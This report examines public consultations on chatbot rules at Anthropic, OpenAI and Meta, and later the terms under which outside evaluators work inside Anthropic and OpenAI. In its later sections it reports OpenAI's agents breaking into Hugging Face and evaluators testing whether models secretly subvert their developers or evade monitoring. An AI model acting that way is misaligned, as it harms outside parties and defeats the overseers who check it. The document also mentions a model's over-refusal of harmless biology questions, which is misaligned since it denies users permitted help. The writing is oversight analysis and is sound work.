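Testers can measure how often a model refuses harmless questions about biology, but they have no special authority to decide how many refusals people should put up with. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have taken some questions of that kind to the public by running or paying for consultations on how AI systems should behave, mostly with people they recruited online. No published account describes asking participants whether or when to release a model, though one exercise came close.

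| Exercise | Participants | What they did | How organisers combined the answers | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI (Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023) | 1,002 adults in the United States | Voted on rules for a chatbot and proposed their own | Kept rules that two opinion groups both supported | An experimental model, and later one principle for Claude |
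| Democratic Inputs to AI (OpenAI, 2023) | At least 500 required for each of ten projects | Answered questions mostly about model behaviour | Each team used its own method | No rule or model that OpenAI named |
| Community Forum on Generative AI (Meta and Stanford, 2023) | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Rated proposals about chatbots before and after discussing them | Compared the two sets of ratings | Unclear |
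| Collective alignment (OpenAI, 2025) | About 1,000 people living in 19 countries | Ranked possible answers to a chatbot's users | Staff and AI models inferred rules from the rankings | Some wording in OpenAI's rules for its models |
| CoVal (OpenAI, 2026) | The same people, then 982 in a follow-up | Rated and wrote criteria for good answers | Kept up to four compatible criteria per request | A public dataset |

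### From a participant's statement to a trained principle

In a training method called Constitutional AI, an AI model compares two answers to the same request and picks the one that better fits a written principle. The developer then trains the chatbot to favour answers like the ones picked. Anthropic calls its list of principles a constitution. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to write one based on public votes. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process in enough detail to follow one idea from start to finish.

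A survey company recruited Americans to match the adult population by age, gender, income and region. They used Polis, an online tool that lets people vote on short statements and then add their own. Some participants wrote that an AI should be accessible to people with disabilities, understanding of them, adaptable and flexible. None of the 21 example statements the researchers had written to start the voting mentioned disability, so the idea came from the participants.

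The participants wrote 1,127 statements in all. The researchers cut these to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant. An algorithm then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and the researchers scored each statement:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees).

Multiplying the shares penalises statements that one group dislikes. Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. If 86% of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.86 × 0.86 ≈ 0.74. If 99% of A and 60% of B agree, overall support is still 86%, but the score is only 0.59. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the first statement would get into the constitution.

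Three researchers separately merged overlapping statements, then settled their differences. The disability statements were included as an instruction to choose the response "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities".

Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own, keeping everything else the same. On a test for social stereotypes, the public's model was less biased in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. The two models did about equally well at maths and language. Huang and colleagues could not directly check whether a model followed a given principle, so they could only suggest that one of the public's principles had helped.

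That model was an experiment, but Anthropic reported in its Claude 3 model card (March 2024) that it had added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. This is probably the clearest case of the public changing a rule in a released model. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. Of the rest, this is the only one the company reported adding, and Anthropic rather than the voters chose it.

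### What the researchers decided for the voters

The researchers also limited the public's constitution to the 95 most widely supported ideas, because Anthropic's constitution contained 95 and they thought training was more likely to work if the two were similar. They removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way to do so. That was a sensible reason in 2023, but a company could give a model a way to report it, and many people would want a say in whether it should.

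Voters also couldn't rank the principles. Their constitution includes instructions to be as helpful as possible and to choose the least dangerous response, but when these conflict, the model has to balance them without guidance from the voters. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such trade-offs need much more human input.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves "a kind of rule by the majority". The scoring method partly addresses this, since a large group can't outvote a smaller one that mostly disagrees. But it protects only the two groups that the algorithm found. Blind participants, for example, would probably have been spread across both, and a statement's score would hardly have changed even if all of them had opposed it.

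The method also favours statements that few people would oppose, such as that an AI should be reliable or tell the truth. Huang and colleagues see the high level of agreement as a good sign for legitimacy, though they note that people who share a principle may disagree about how to apply it. A proposal to withhold a useful but dangerous model would divide people much more, so it would probably not get the level of agreement the method requires.

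### OpenAI pays for experiments in democracy

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI. OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates, and "ultimately decide[s] on an outcome". The outcomes would not bind OpenAI, at least for now. OpenAI suggested questions such as whether an assistant should give medical advice, offer emotional support, or identify people's race or gender from a photograph, but teams could also propose their own.

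OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports what the program's winning teams learned. Nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries applied, and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts on democratic governance chose the winners. One team produced guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that had over 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. But each of its sessions also included a few people who thought it wrong to stop an assistant answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and majority voting left them with rules they strongly opposed.

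Many teams found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the next. If so, a company can't rely on one consultation to settle a rule for years. Some teams also found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, and that optimists were more enthusiastic about how models behaved. A company that recruits online may get more favourable answers than the public would give.

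OpenAI said at the outset that finding better methods mattered more than the answers. In its report on the results, OpenAI named no rule or model that had changed because of them, but it announced a new team, Collective Alignment, to build public input into its systems.

### From rankings to a revised rule

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. Some of the changes it announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) drew on pilot studies with about 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more elaborate exercise that followed in August. Participants read invented requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each, and gave their reasons, all without reading the Model Spec.

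OpenAI chose the requests and generated the answers. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) later listed the twelve principles behind the requests, including fairness, empathy, erotica and political manipulation. OpenAI already thought people could reasonably disagree about all twelve, and participants had no chance to disagree with it about anything else.

To find out whether people agreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers according to the document. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI concluded that they largely agreed with the Model Spec, but the model might instead have matched people's preferences because of its earlier training. As OpenAI acknowledged, it had previously trained the model on data about human preferences. OpenAI could check by reversing some of the document's rules and seeing how far the agreement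 fell.

Researchers and AI models then looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed new wording. OpenAI's staff weighed each proposal against safety policy, practical limits and changes they were already planning. Staff were less likely to accept changes to higher-ranking rules, particularly those that neither users nor outside developers can override.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the exercise, reproduces one revision that OpenAI accepted. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" unless it exploited the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. "General" could have referred to the subject or to the audience. The new text allows content for a broad audience even if it concerns a particular politician or party. A chatbot could therefore write a leaflet for one candidate, which the old wording left unclear, but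 not a different leaflet designed to manipulate each voter.

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) describes a change to OpenAI's Model Spec as a clarification, the company's term for one that fits its existing principles. OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals, so it doesn't know whether they would have recognised the proposals as their own.

OpenAI did not adopt two popular proposals that would have changed what it allowed. Many participants wanted the chatbot to write more tailored political messages. OpenAI refused because campaigns might use them to target individuals on a large scale. That was probably right, but participants had looked at one answer at a time, which doesn't show the effect of a campaign sending out a million different messages. OpenAI could have explained the risk to participants and asked them again.

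### Opposite advice about erotica

The other proposal was to allow erotica for consenting adults. A large share of participants supported it, but OpenAI said in August 2025 that it needed more research and product work first. Seven weeks later Altman promised the feature for December. OpenAI's council of well-being experts reportedly opposed it, and in March 2026 the company put it on hold.

The public and the expert council gave OpenAI opposite advice about the same feature. OpenAI's plans matched the public's advice in October and the council's in March, though it is not clear that either group changed them. A company that consults both can usually cite someone who supports its decision. OpenAI published the public's views but apparently not the council's.

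The participants and the council may have disagreed less than it seems. OpenAI acknowledged that participants had judged erotica without considering children's safety or users' emotional dependence on the chatbot, which were the council's two main objections. OpenAI could have got the public's view on a real release decision by giving a public panel the council's reasons and the error rate of its age checks, then asking whether to launch in December.

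### What disappears in a summary

Hitzig and colleagues released more of the 2025 participants' responses. For each request, participants had rated six criteria for a good answer and could add their own. After removing unclear and irrelevant entries, the researchers had about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. They then made a shorter version with at most four criteria per request, chosen to be popular and compatible with each other.

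One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny, the custom of men having several wives, in rural Senegal. Under one criterion, the chatbot should not add moral or religious commentary unless asked, while under another it should explain the Islamic context. The short version omits both criteria, so a reader wouldn't know that the two conflicted. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants. They also published the full version, so anybody can see what they left out, which was not possible with most of the expert advice in earlier cases.

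In a follow-up study, 685 of the original participants, along with 297 new people from 31 countries, ranked new answers to some of the same requests. They preferred the answer that did better on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The criteria therefore predict other people's preferences only modestly. OpenAI presented the dataset as a research tool and said the criteria did not represent its own views.

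### Meta's forums let people talk first

Participants in the Anthropic experiment and OpenAI's 2025 exercise did not discuss anything with one another. Neither exercise would count as a democratic process under OpenAI's 2023 definition, which required deliberation.

Meta runs its Community Forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, using a method called deliberative polling. Organisers survey a sample of people meant to reflect the population. Participants then read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and answer the survey again. The second survey shows what they think after learning about the subject and hearing from people who disagree. In December 2022, Meta held a forum on bullying and harassment in virtual reality with more than 6,000 people from 32 countries.

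The 2023 forum was about chatbots, including where they should get their information and how human they should seem. Most participants were willing to accept chatbots that behaved like people and used past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users knew. This finding is hard to link to a particular rule in Meta's products. Meta could cite it to support launching a chatbot with a personality and a memory, but critics could also fairly cite it against Meta if users didn't realise what the chatbot remembered.

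Better deliberation doesn't give participants control over the agenda. After hours of discussion, participants in Meta's forum could decide that a chatbot should disclose its memory, but Meta had set the forum's purpose.

### Whether questions about behaviour distract from release

When OpenAI announced its grants, it wrote that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight". But it limited the grants to how models behave, because it could test the answers by comparing a model that followed a recommended policy with one that didn't. It can't easily run the same comparison on the launch of a dangerous model.

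Critics can object that consultations like these draw attention to less important decisions. A company that asks a thousand people how its chatbot should discuss politics appears to share power, but its executives alone still decide whether to release a model that can break into computer networks. Huang and colleagues warn that their own work could distract from public input into how companies are governed, or that people could mistake their method for a suitable way to provide that input.

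OpenAI's descriptions give some support to this worry. Its *Model Spec* (2025) includes a commitment that humanity should control how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as one way to help keep humanity in control. But a thousand people who rank answers don't control anything, because OpenAI may set their views aside. OpenAI was more modest in 2023, when it called its democratic experiments a complement to government regulation and not a substitute.

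Nobody has shown that public consultations distract attention from dangerous releases. Journalists might cover both a consultation on chatbot manners and a dangerous release. Taking part in a consultation might even make people more demanding, since two of OpenAI's grant teams found that participants came away with more faith in the public's ability to guide AI.

Defenders of the current agenda can reply that behaviour matters more to most users. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day has a bigger stake in how it handles medical questions or suicidal thoughts than in whether the next model comes out in May or June. This is a good reason to consult people about behaviour, but it hardly applies to people who bear the risks of a model they don't use.

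A better argument against consulting the public on release decisions is that these depend on evidence that is secret or very technical. Members of the public couldn't have judged whether GPT-6 Astra could break into a well-defended browser, and showing them exactly how it did so might have helped attackers. Consulting them just before each launch would also take time, and a company racing its competitors might rush it.

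A panel could answer some questions about release without confidential information or expertise. Astra refused more dangerous biology requests than its predecessor, but also more harmless ones, and a panel could say how much inconvenience to students and researchers is worth the extra protection. It could also say whether a company should wait for outside testers to check the final version, or whether hospitals should get time to repair their systems before the public gets a model that can attack those systems. The Europeans who rated procedures for approving pesticides answered similar questions without reading any toxicology.

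A company could put such questions to a panel every year and publish the answers as conditions for later releases. The company's experts would still judge whether a particular model met the conditions, and the company could still overrule the panel. But if the panel had asked for two weeks of outside testing and the company allowed three days, the public would know that the company had not met the panel's condition.

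### Who speaks for users around the world

Anthropic's experiment included only people in the United States. They also had to have recently read about generative AI and discussed it with family or friends, because pilot participants who knew little about it had given poor answers. The survey company's tools didn't let the researchers balance the sample by race. The sample therefore consisted of people who were already interested in AI, and Huang and colleagues are careful not to present the participants' views as the will of the American public.

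OpenAI's 2025 exercise reached much further, but about a third of its participants lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. The rest lived in 18 other countries, with an average of about 37 people in each. Even if OpenAI had picked them at random, the margin of error for a typical country would have been about 16 percentage points. Participants also had to read English. Language can be a barrier even when organisers try to avoid it. One of OpenAI's grant teams found in the Philippines that speech recognition software transcribed Tagalog and other local languages poorly.

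Recruiting more people would make these estimates more precise, but it wouldn't settle whose view should count. In one request in OpenAI's dataset, an imaginary parent wanted help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The short list of criteria required the chatbot to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as any others. In 2019 Pew Research Center surveys, 94% of Swedes but only 7% of Nigerians said society should accept homosexuality. A perfectly representative world sample would produce an average of such views, and many people in both countries would object to a chatbot that followed that average.

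OpenAI suggests it might eventually offer several defaults that reflect different values. This could work for a chatbot's tone or its treatment of religion, though a minority within each country would still get the majority's default. It would not work for the release of a model with dangerous capabilities, because someone in a country that welcomed the model could use it to attack a hospital in a country that didn't.

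## Evaluators inside the companies: access, payment and the right to publish

Apollo Research had three days with a nearly final version of GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. More time would have helped, but Apollo's researchers have argued since 2025 that testing a finished model is too late. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected AI companies to use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else could, and considered this a key source of both benefits and risks. According to Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, a company can use such a system to automate the work of its AI researchers, its scarcest resource, out of sight of competitors and outside overseers. It might never release some of these models.

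METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) makes a similar case. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Makers of cars and toys test a product before they sell it because the main danger comes when customers use it. But an AI model can attack somebody's computers while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. That month, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quoted Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, as saying that a smart model with bad aims would already cause harm during training or internal tests.

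The argument is persuasive for harm that a model causes by itself. It is weaker for misuse, because criminals can't use a model without access to it. Tests before release therefore still matter, but evaluators who work inside a company can also examine decisions the company never announces, such as whether to let a new model help build its successor.

### Six METR staff at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun working inside the company. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment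 risk.

The evaluators may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears architecture leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it will generally try to share details, after internal approval, when a risk assessment needs them. The team also does not share its work with the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

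This is the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is setting up.

| Level | What evaluators see | Whether they can publish | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | What they need for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic may redact | No organisation reported |
| Third | Roughly what an employee in risk assessment sees | Much as at the second level | METR |

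At the two higher levels, Anthropic may redact only information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. These terms may be partly the result of hard bargaining. Reuters had reported earlier the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

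A veto over publication would be damaging because readers can't tell a suppressed review from one that never took place. The panel in the earlier illustration objected to 70% of unsafe releases and 10% of safe ones, and 80% of all releases were safe. Suppose a company sends half of its releases to that panel, doesn't say which, and blocks publication of every objection. Out of 100 releases, 50 get no review and 11 get an objection that nobody outside sees. Of these 61 releases, 44 are safe, so a reader who finds no review would put the chance of safety at about 72%. Only 4 of the 11 releases that drew an objection (36%) are safe. If the company instead announces each review when it begins, readers can treat a missing report as a warning.

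SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and has already published a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic announced the current review, so people will notice if it doesn't appear. But Anthropic also said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish once the review is finished. That may be a sensible way to build a new partnership, but it gives SecureBio a reason to avoid displeasing Anthropic while writing the review.

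### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk assessments for about a year before its six staff started working inside the company. In May 2026 it published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). Anthropic had concluded that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed, but thought the report did not contain enough evidence to establish this.

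Part of that evidence came from a survey of how people at Anthropic used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It also objected that the report left out the danger of AI greatly speeding up AI research before AI could do all of that research. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of what people had learned since the release, including from METR's own tests.

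METR then published an updated review that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. So the review seems to have improved Anthropic's public argument, but it could not have affected the release of Opus 4.6, which had already happened.

Anthropic kept stronger rights over an October review of its next report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal version of the August report, under terms that predated the new levels of access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing the company's comments. This is to Anthropic's credit, though one review doesn't show how the company would treat a much more damaging one.

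Anthropic redacted far more in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Over about 11 weeks, the evaluators interviewed employees and studied internal data that Anthropic provided. The main result, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Much of the help came from models that Anthropic had not released, as Apollo had expected.

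Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still give its broad conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether a finding depended on redacted material. Readers can therefore check only some of the reasons for METR's conclusions. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the missing parts include the analysis of what might slow progress, which is important for predicting what will happen next.

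Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions in a public reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the danger worse.

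His safety argument is a good one, but it justifies the same secrecy that Anthropic would want for business reasons, so outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions were made for safety. If a second organisation read the same evidence and said whether it agreed with METR, readers would not have to depend on one team's judgment. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that METR's own team disagreed about some of the evidence, which would make a second opinion particularly useful here.

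On the same day, METR published a shorter paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers part of the company's August report. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote for herself, went further and read the larger study as showing that Anthropic had by then crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

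Meyer and Rowan expected organisations that adopt procedures for show to keep inspectors at a distance. Anthropic instead let METR interview its researchers and publish doubts about its thresholds, in the month Anthropic planned to go public. This is some evidence that the review was not just for show. The evidence would be stronger if the main finding had been bad for business, but investors may have been pleased to learn that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as a year earlier.

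McCandlish wrote that this work was separate from the embedded evaluators. As of the start of December 2026, METR's six staff do not seem to have published anything under the October terms, so outsiders do not yet know how broadly the narrow categories are applied in practice.

### OpenAI's agreements with four organisations

The four agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 cover different subjects and give the organisations different amounts of access. The table draws on ITPro, on thezvi, who quoted the announcements at length, and on Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI.

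| Organisation | What it will examine | Reported limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; agreed questions and models; staff contacts that OpenAI selects |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards; later, how well OpenAI monitors its models | One training run at first; a narrower scope than METR had proposed; only a preliminary agreement on monitoring |
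| Transluce | What is missing from OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, so that OpenAI can find and fix faults | "Deep access", which the announcements don't define |

METR may set its own priorities within the training run it studies, and Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subversion, that demanding tests don't provoke it, that models have not attempted it when OpenAI's staff used them, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Covering internal use is an advance on a three-day test before launch. Apollo's work will also take far longer than the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones reported that outside researchers had six days on site for that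 investigation and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were less reliable than people.

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property. It agreed not to withhold data just because they were unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo may suggest employees to talk to, but OpenAI chooses them. If another employee approaches Apollo's researchers, the researchers must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial.

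Apollo will publish two reports that set out its methods, its conclusions and the questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions, but it may not request a removal because a finding is unwelcome. Apollo can then explain how the removals affect what readers can judge for themselves.

A stricter rule applies to anything Apollo learns in conversation. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way, such as from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say that OpenAI refused and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks and rumours, but it also lets the company block publication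 of facts for which the only evidence is an employee's word.

Even these terms allow more openness than an earlier pilot at OpenAI by METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research. The full report on that pilot ran to 61 pages, but the public got only a broad summary, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

### Five conditions for credible evaluation

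More than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September, before either company had announced its terms. The table compares the letter's five conditions with what is publicly known about the agreements.

| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and no pay that depends on findings | METR largely meets it; Accenture does not, because of its other business with Anthropic | METR takes no pay; Goodfire's work mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |
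| Several organisations with different expertise, free to report how they disagree | Several, but only METR has the highest access | Four, each with its own subject |
| Openness about methods, findings and terms; direct contact with the board; redactions only for listed reasons | METR may dispute redactions; no reported right to address the board | Apollo may explain the effect of redactions; no reported right to address the board |
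| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | METR has its own donors; no reported protection from lawsuits | The same for METR; no reported protection for the others |
| The access of a highly privileged employee, except to data belonging to customers and other third parties | Close, apart from the models' architecture | No; access depends on the agreed assessment |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer to meeting the signatories' conditions than OpenAI's agreements do, though Anthropic's November redactions would have been hard to judge by those conditions. The signatories accept redactions that protect intellectual property, so Anthropic could have removed a lot of evidence under their terms too.

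The right to contact the board directly would have helped Nathan Labenz, a GPT-4 tester who had no approved way to take his worries to OpenAI's directors. If evaluators can speak to directors without permission, executives can't keep a serious warning from the board that supervises them. Either company could add this right with little difficulty.

Some of the letter's signatories work for evaluators, which stood to gain from rules that gave them more access. They include Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, and a member of METR's policy staff, though all of them signed in a personal capacity. But two months later Transluce accepted OpenAI's terms, which are well below what Steinhardt had called a minimum. Perhaps Transluce thought that limited access was better than none. If several evaluators think this way, a company that can choose among them has little reason to offer more.

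### Who pays, and what else evaluators need

METR's *Featured Research* states that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given METR access to models and tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of a model. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, and donations cover its costs. It therefore has no fee to lose if it criticises a company, but it still needs the company's permission to do the next study.

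Anthropic gave METR far more access by October, even after the critical review in May. That counts against the idea that companies drop evaluators who embarrass them, at least at Anthropic. A more careful evaluator might still wonder how much embarrassment the company would tolerate.

Anthropic named Accenture, a large consultancy, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay directly for the work, which Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out.

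The partnership could influence Accenture more than the fee does. Suppose a consultancy earns $5 million for an evaluation and expects $200 million from its other business with the same company. If a harsh report raised the chance of losing that business by five percentage points, the expected loss would be $10 million, twice the fee. These figures are invented, and nobody has shown that Accenture has softened a finding. Accenture could be more independent in one respect, because it has enough other clients to survive without Anthropic.

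Companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, but American law bars those accountants from selling many kinds of consulting to listed companies they audit, because legislators worried about this conflict of interest. Clubic reports that Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent of the company, holding no shares in it and not relying on it financially or operationally. Anthropic could reasonably argue that Accenture does not rely on it, but that argument would not satisfy the Forum's condition, which excludes evaluators that have other significant business with the company, whether or not they rely on that business.

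Goodfire shows how hard it can be to separate evaluators from suppliers. Its tools help researchers see inside a model, so OpenAI can use its work to repair models as well as to assess them. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is fairly good evidence that Goodfire values its independence. Still, thezvi thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work, and a supplier's progress report is a poor substitute for an outside assessment of a model's safety.

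### Three dismissed researchers and an approved list

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, so the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers also concerns evaluators' work. OpenAI accused the three of sharing confidential material. The researchers warned that the dismissals would frighten other safety staff, and said they were worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise to embed evaluators.

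One of the three researchers, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. His job included helping outsiders understand what had happened inside the company. Someone in that position can find it hard to tell where helping an evaluator ends and leaking a secret begins, and OpenAI and the researchers disagree about whether the three leaked secrets. Outsiders can't settle the question without knowing what material the three shared, with whom, and with what permission.

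If OpenAI's account is right, it enforced a rule that most companies have. Evaluators may benefit from that, because a company that can't control leaks will share less with anybody. If the researchers are right, OpenAI removed people who took outside scrutiny seriously. Either way, an engineer deciding how frank to be with Apollo now knows that a colleague who dealt with evaluators lost his job.

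The Forum's letter doesn't solve this problem. Its signatories want companies to allow candid private conversations with staff, but they ask for protection from retaliation only for the evaluators. A company could meet that condition and still punish an employee who told an evaluator something useful. Evaluators would learn more if the company promised in writing that staff may answer their questions, and named someone who could quickly decide what was too secret to discuss.

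### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

In September 2026 Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, compared this promise with the November terms and noted that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Ordinary employees can question colleagues without getting them approved first. Korbak called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" and said OpenAI wanted to withdraw it quietly.

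OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and could get formal statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, wrote that OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

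Much of that is true. Apollo can examine training data, rewards and versions of a model saved partway through training. Few outside testers have ever seen these at OpenAI. Restricting a first experiment is also sensible when the evaluators work for rivals too.

But none of this makes the access employee-like. OpenAI's point about standards doesn't explain the gap either, because Altman chose the standard himself in September. By November, OpenAI also had the Forum's letter to go by, and Anthropic had given METR broad access a month earlier. Mother Jones noted METR's October proposal that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI may have good reasons for offering less, but then it should say that it changed its mind.

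OpenAI presented the assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in late September. thezvi observed that OpenAI left out Altman's earlier and stronger promise, so readers who knew only about the Accord would think the company had done what it promised. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had listed fostering trust in the company's evaluations and safeguards as one aim of outside assessment. Evaluators can serve that aim only if they are free to find that the trust is misplaced, and people who remember Altman's September pledge now have reason to doubt that freedom.

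### Whether evaluators can delay a release

None of the reported terms at either company lets an evaluator delay a release or requires the company to respond to a finding. The Forum's signatories didn't ask for these powers, and they described their conditions as incomplete.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, though it admitted that the parallel was imperfect. Examiners who find a dangerous practice can report it to a regulator with the power to stop it. METR's staff can report dangerous practices at Anthropic to the company and to the public, but if Anthropic disagrees with them, its executives still decide whether to go ahead.

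There are reasons not to give evaluators a veto yet. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to make test results informative about anything beyond the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said tests become less reliable as systems grow more complex. Evaluators with a veto would sometimes block a safe model because of a bad test, and they would hold that power without having been elected.

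A right to pause a launch would be much less disruptive. Suppose the panel in the earlier illustration could delay any release it objected to by two weeks. Out of 100 releases, it would delay 22, of which 8 were safe. The delays to safe releases would total sixteen weeks, but the company would have to re-examine 14 of the 20 unsafe ones while it could still change them. It could still release all of them afterwards, so its executives would remain responsible for the decision.

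Requiring a reply would be even less of a burden. A contract could require the company to respond publicly within, say, 30 days to any finding that a safety claim lacks support, and before launch if the claim concerns a model it is about to release. McCandlish replied to METR publicly within a day and promised a report on Anthropic's compliance with its own policy. That was a real response, but it was voluntary, and the next executive may choose not to give one.

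Without such rights, evaluators' influence on a company depends on what they publish. Neither OpenAI nor its four assessors seem to have published a report from the November agreements by the start of December 2026, and Apollo did not say when its four months would begin.

### What the law adds

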